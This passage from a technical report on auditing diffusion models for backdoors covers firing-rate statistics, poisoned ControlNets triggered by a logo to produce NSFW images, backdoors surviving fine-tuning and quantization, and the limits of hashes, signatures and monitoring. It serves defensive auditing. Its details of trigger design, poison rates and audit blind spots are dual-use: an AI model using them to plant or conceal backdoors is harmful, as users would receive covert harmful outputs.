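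| Images in the clean audit | Upper limit on $p$ | Targets per day the limit still allows | Cost of the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 | $27 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 | $90 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 | $2,700 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 | $27,000 |

To limit the expected number of targets to one, the auditor needs to audit three times as many images as the service will generate in the period, or about 1.1 billion for a full year. A large service should therefore keep searching its output after the audit. For someone who plans to make only 1,000 images, a clean audit of 10,000 limits the expected number of targets to 0.3.

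### An attacker who wants to corrupt a dataset

This attacker needs enough marked images in the dataset to change what a classifier learns, so the firing rate can't be arbitrarily low. If the dataset has $N$ images and the attack needs $k$ marked ones, $p$ must be about $k/N$. The number of images for a 95% chance of a hit is then

$$n\approx\frac{3}{p}=\frac{3N}{k}$$

In one of Aiken and colleagues' experiments, about 27 marked images in 40,000 were enough. An audit would need about 4,400 images to detect that rate, or 11% of the dataset's size. Nobody has shown that 27 would also be enough in a dataset of a million images. If they were, $p$ could fall to 0.0027% and the audit would need 111,000 images, which is again 11%. An audit of fixed size therefore offers less protection as the planned dataset grows.

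It is better to search the dataset itself before training on it. The dataset contains every marked image that the classifier will see, so finding them depends only on whether the search can recognise the mark.

### Do attackers without access to the input need chance firings?

Aiken and colleagues argue that attackers who can't tamper with a victim's noise need the backdoor to fire naturally, at a rate they can control. This is correct for users who run a model without prompts and draw the noise with their own software, because a backdoor that never fires on that noise can't harm them.

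However, an attacker who doesn't mind who the victim is may need only a very low firing rate. Suppose 10,000 people download a model and each generates 1,000 images. At a rate of 0.0001%, their ten million images would contain about ten target images, but each person would have only a 0.1% chance of seeing one. An attacker with a particular victim in mind needs a much higher rate. Aiken and colleagues found that the size and timing of the trigger strongly affected the rate, but they didn't choose a rate in advance and then achieve it.

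The argument also covers only noise. An attacker may be able to reach a victim through a prompt, or through an image that the victim gives the model as a guide.

### A backdoor in an added component

A ControlNet is an add-on network that lets a user steer a diffusion model with an image, such as an edge map (a drawing of the outlines in a photograph). In *Losing Control*, Lapid and Dubin (2025) planted backdoors in ControlNets without changing the diffusion model's own weights. They counted more than 1,100 ControlNets on Hugging Face, where anyone can upload one with little or no verification.

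To make a poisoned example, they stamped their company's logo on the bottom-right corner of a photograph, covering 10% of its area, computed the edge map, and paired it with a "not safe for work" (NSFW) image. For each of two datasets, they used 1,000 images for training, 50 for validation and 100 for testing. They counted an attack as successful if a classifier rated the output more than 70% likely to be NSFW and the output was close to the target in CLIP's embedding space.

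| Training images | Diffusion model | 1% poisoned | 5% poisoned | 10% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (everyday objects) | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 91% | 100% | 89% |
| ImageNet (everyday objects) | Stable Diffusion 2 | 90% | 98% | 100% |
| CelebA-HQ (faces) | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 64% | 96% | 96% |
| CelebA-HQ (faces) | Stable Diffusion 2 | 98% | 74% | 92% |

At a poison rate of 1%, about ten poisoned examples gave a success rate of at least 90% in three of the four setups. But for faces with Stable Diffusion 2, raising the poison rate from 1% to 5% lowered the success rate from 98% to 74%. That drop is too large to be chance in 100 test images, so results may vary considerably between training runs.

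The backdoor also depended on the conditioning scale, which sets how strongly the ControlNet influences the image, and much less on the number of denoising steps. With 5% poisoning, the NSFW scores were near zero below a scale of 0.4, even with the trigger present. In three of the setups, the scores rose steeply once the scale passed 0.5 and levelled off by 0.7. In the setup using faces with Stable Diffusion 2, the score reached only about 0.65 at full scale. An auditor who tested at a scale of 0.3 could miss a backdoor that works almost every time at 0.7.

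Lapid and Dubin conclude that clean inputs give images indistinguishable from those of an unpoisoned model. But they don't report quality figures for an unpoisoned ControlNet, or how often clean edge maps produced the backdoor's target. Even if none of 100 test images showed the target, the rate could still be as high as about 3%.

An audit of the diffusion model alone can't find this backdoor, because the altered weights are in the ControlNet's file. The attacker also doesn't need to supply the trigger. If it were the logo of a popular photo website, a designer could supply it by accident in a downloaded photograph. The auditor should test each ControlNet together with the model, using the kinds of photograph the user will supply and the highest scale the user will choose.

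### Changes after the audit

A small fine-tune such as a LoRA file adjusts an existing model's weights, so the combination the user will run also needs an audit. A full fine-tune on new data can plant a new backdoor and may not remove an old one. The US standards institute NIST (2025) notes that researchers have found backdoors that survive further fine-tuning and safety training. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, recommends that developers treat a major update as a new version and test it again.

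Switching samplers can change which images a backdoor affects. Aiken and colleagues tested one traffic-sign model by adding the trigger to the noise and requesting classes other than the victim class. None of the images sampled with DDPM contained the magenta square, but 11.7% of those sampled with DDIM did.

The user may also run a different file from the one the auditor tested. Many people download quantized models, which store the weights at lower precision to save memory, and these are often made by someone other than the model's developer. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 popular collections of quantized language models. None recorded enough information for an outsider to repeat the conversion and get exactly the same file, because the file format has no place for details of the software build.

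In a trial on four collections, Liu and Tsai could not reproduce any of the files in one common 4-bit format from the published details alone. Given two more settings, they reproduced seven of the eight quantized files they tried, bit for bit. An exact match proves that the file was converted from the original weights without tampering, but any backdoor in those weights is preserved in the conversion.

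### What other evidence proves

No kind of evidence in this table proves that a model is clean, but each can rule out something that an output audit can't.

| Evidence | What it establishes | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Matching file hash | The file is identical to the one behind the published hash | That file already had a backdoor |
| Valid signature | The holder of a particular key signed these exact files | The signer planted a backdoor or overlooked one |
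| Training records | What the developer claims to have used | The records are false or the data are poisoned |
| Retraining from known data | The new weights don't come from the uploader | The data contain a backdoor |
| Random seeds chosen by the user | No attacker chose the initial noise | Triggers in prompts or images, and chance firings |
| Monitoring in use | How often recognisable targets appear on real inputs | Unrecognised targets, and harm before the first alarm |

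A matching hash, or checksum, shows that nobody has altered a file since the developer published the hash. ETSI requires developers to release hashes for the model components they share. In March 2026, Australia and seven other countries issued joint guidance, which NCSC-NZ published as *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026). The guidance warns that hashes and signatures check a file only against its source and don't reveal changes made before publication.

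A signature adds the publisher's identity. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, distinguishes three kinds of signed claim in *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025). A signer can vouch for a model's exact contents, for how it was made, or for a property such as a test score. In each case, the user first has to decide whether to trust the signer, because a stranger can sign a backdoored model as easily as a clean one. Even a stranger's signature is useful for checking whether a later update comes from the same signer.

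*Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced a free tool for signing models of any format and size. According to CoSAI, NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. But *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that enforcing signature checks on downloads is still manual. Signing completely eliminates the risk of a dishonest distributor altering a model, as CoSAI claims, only if users check the signature against a key they already trust.

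The signature should also cover the whole release. As *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) points out, publishers often sign only some files, such as the weights, and leave templates, metadata and surrounding code open to tampering. For a diffusion model, the signed files should include the text encoder, the decoder and the sampler settings.

### Training records and retraining

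ETSI recommends that developers record the source of their training data and when they obtained it, because people usually discover poisoned data only after training, if at all. If a website turns out to have hosted poisoned pictures, users can use these records to check whether their model learned from it. Operators who choose a poorly documented model must be able to justify that choice in writing and carry out a risk assessment.

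Retraining from known data removes the need to trust the uploader's weights, but a poisoned dataset will poison the new model too, as it did in Pan and colleagues' experiments. Retraining is feasible for small models, such as those trained on CIFAR-10, but rarely for large ones.

NCSC-NZ and its partners suggest reproducible builds, in which a user recreates a model from its components and compares checksums. This works well for ordinary software. Liu and Tsai note that more than 96% of the packages in the Linux distribution Debian can be rebuilt exactly. Training is harder to repeat exactly because small rounding differences between machines accumulate over many updates, so different weights would not prove that the uploader had lied.

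### Monitoring in use

A service can extend the audit by searching the images its users request. At a million images a day and a firing rate of 0.001%, the first target would appear after about two and a half hours on average. If the target is one fixed image, a typical day's output would contain about ten copies. The service would have to exclude repeats from people who reuse a prompt and seed, because these would otherwise overwhelm the search. If the search found no targets in a month, the upper limit on $p$ would be about one in ten million, for targets that the search can recognise.

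ETSI requires operators to log system and user actions, and recommends analysing the logs for unexpected behaviour. NCSC-NZ and its partners recommend monitoring inputs and outputs, since unusual outputs could indicate a backdoor. But a detector with the earlier false-alarm rate of 0.2% would produce about 2,000 false alarms a day alongside the ten targets.

Outside auditors may be able to monitor a service without seeing its weights. *Backdoor Sentinel* proposes that the service give them logs of the network's noise estimates and logs from 500 clean samples. The auditors check the estimates for consistency, using a separate threshold for each denoising step because early estimates normally vary more. In tests on five attacks, this improved average detection accuracy by 11% over existing defences, and the accompanying repair stopped an average of 98.5% of triggered inputs. The auditors must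 still trust the service to supply complete logs.

Monitoring finds a backdoor only after it has been triggered, so the operator should also limit the damage in advance. NIST advises treating a model as an untrusted component and designing the application so that harmful outputs do less damage. An advertising company, for example, could have a person approve each picture before publication. ETSI recommends that operators be able to restore a known good state, and the joint guidance recommends a registry of approved model versions. Both measures make it easier to replace a suspect model quickly.

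### What an audit statement should contain

ETSI requires developers and operators to re-run evaluations on released models they intend to use. Neither the standard nor the joint guidance specifies how many images to generate or what firing rate to rule out, so auditors should report both. Here is an example for a company that wants to use a downloaded model for product pictures:

| Item | Example statement |
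|---|---|
| Auditor | Name, and any connection with the uploader |
| Files tested | Text encoder, denoising network, decoder and sampler settings, with a hash for each |
| Inputs covered | 30,000 different prompts drawn at random from the company's product descriptions |
| Images generated | 30,000, one per prompt, each from fresh noise; DDIM with 50 steps and a guidance weight of 5 |
| Kinds of target sought | One fixed image; competitors' logos |
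| Detectors used | A near-duplicate search for groups of at least three; a logo detector |
| Test of the detectors | The search found all 20 planted groups of three; the logo detector found 180 of 200 planted logos |
| Result | 14 flagged images, all of which the auditor traced to memorised photographs |
| Upper limit on $p$, each at 95% confidence | 0.021% for a fixed image; 0.011% for a competitor's logo |
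| Meaning for this user | At 2,000 images a month, the limits allow about five fixed targets or three logos a year |
| Excluded | Other prompts, samplers and settings; ControlNets and fine-tunes; patches, styles and plausible objects; lower firing rates |
| Valid until | Any change to the files or settings |

The two limits differ because the detectors do. The near-duplicate search needs three copies, so it would miss a target that appeared only once or twice. The chance of at most two copies falls to 5% when the expected number is 6.3, which makes the limit $6.3/n$ instead of $3/n$. The logo detector can find a single target but recognises only 90% of them, so its limit is

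$$p<\frac{3}{0.9\times 30{,}000}\approx 0.011\%$$

An auditor who doesn't test the detector on planted examples has to assume that it finds everything. The examples should resemble the targets a real attacker might choose, because a detector that finds large, clear logos may miss small or faded ones, and the true limit would then be higher.

An auditor can sign the finished statement as a claim, in CoSAI's sense, about the model's properties. The signature ties the statement to the auditor's identity and the file hashes, so anyone can check whether it applies to the copy they downloaded.
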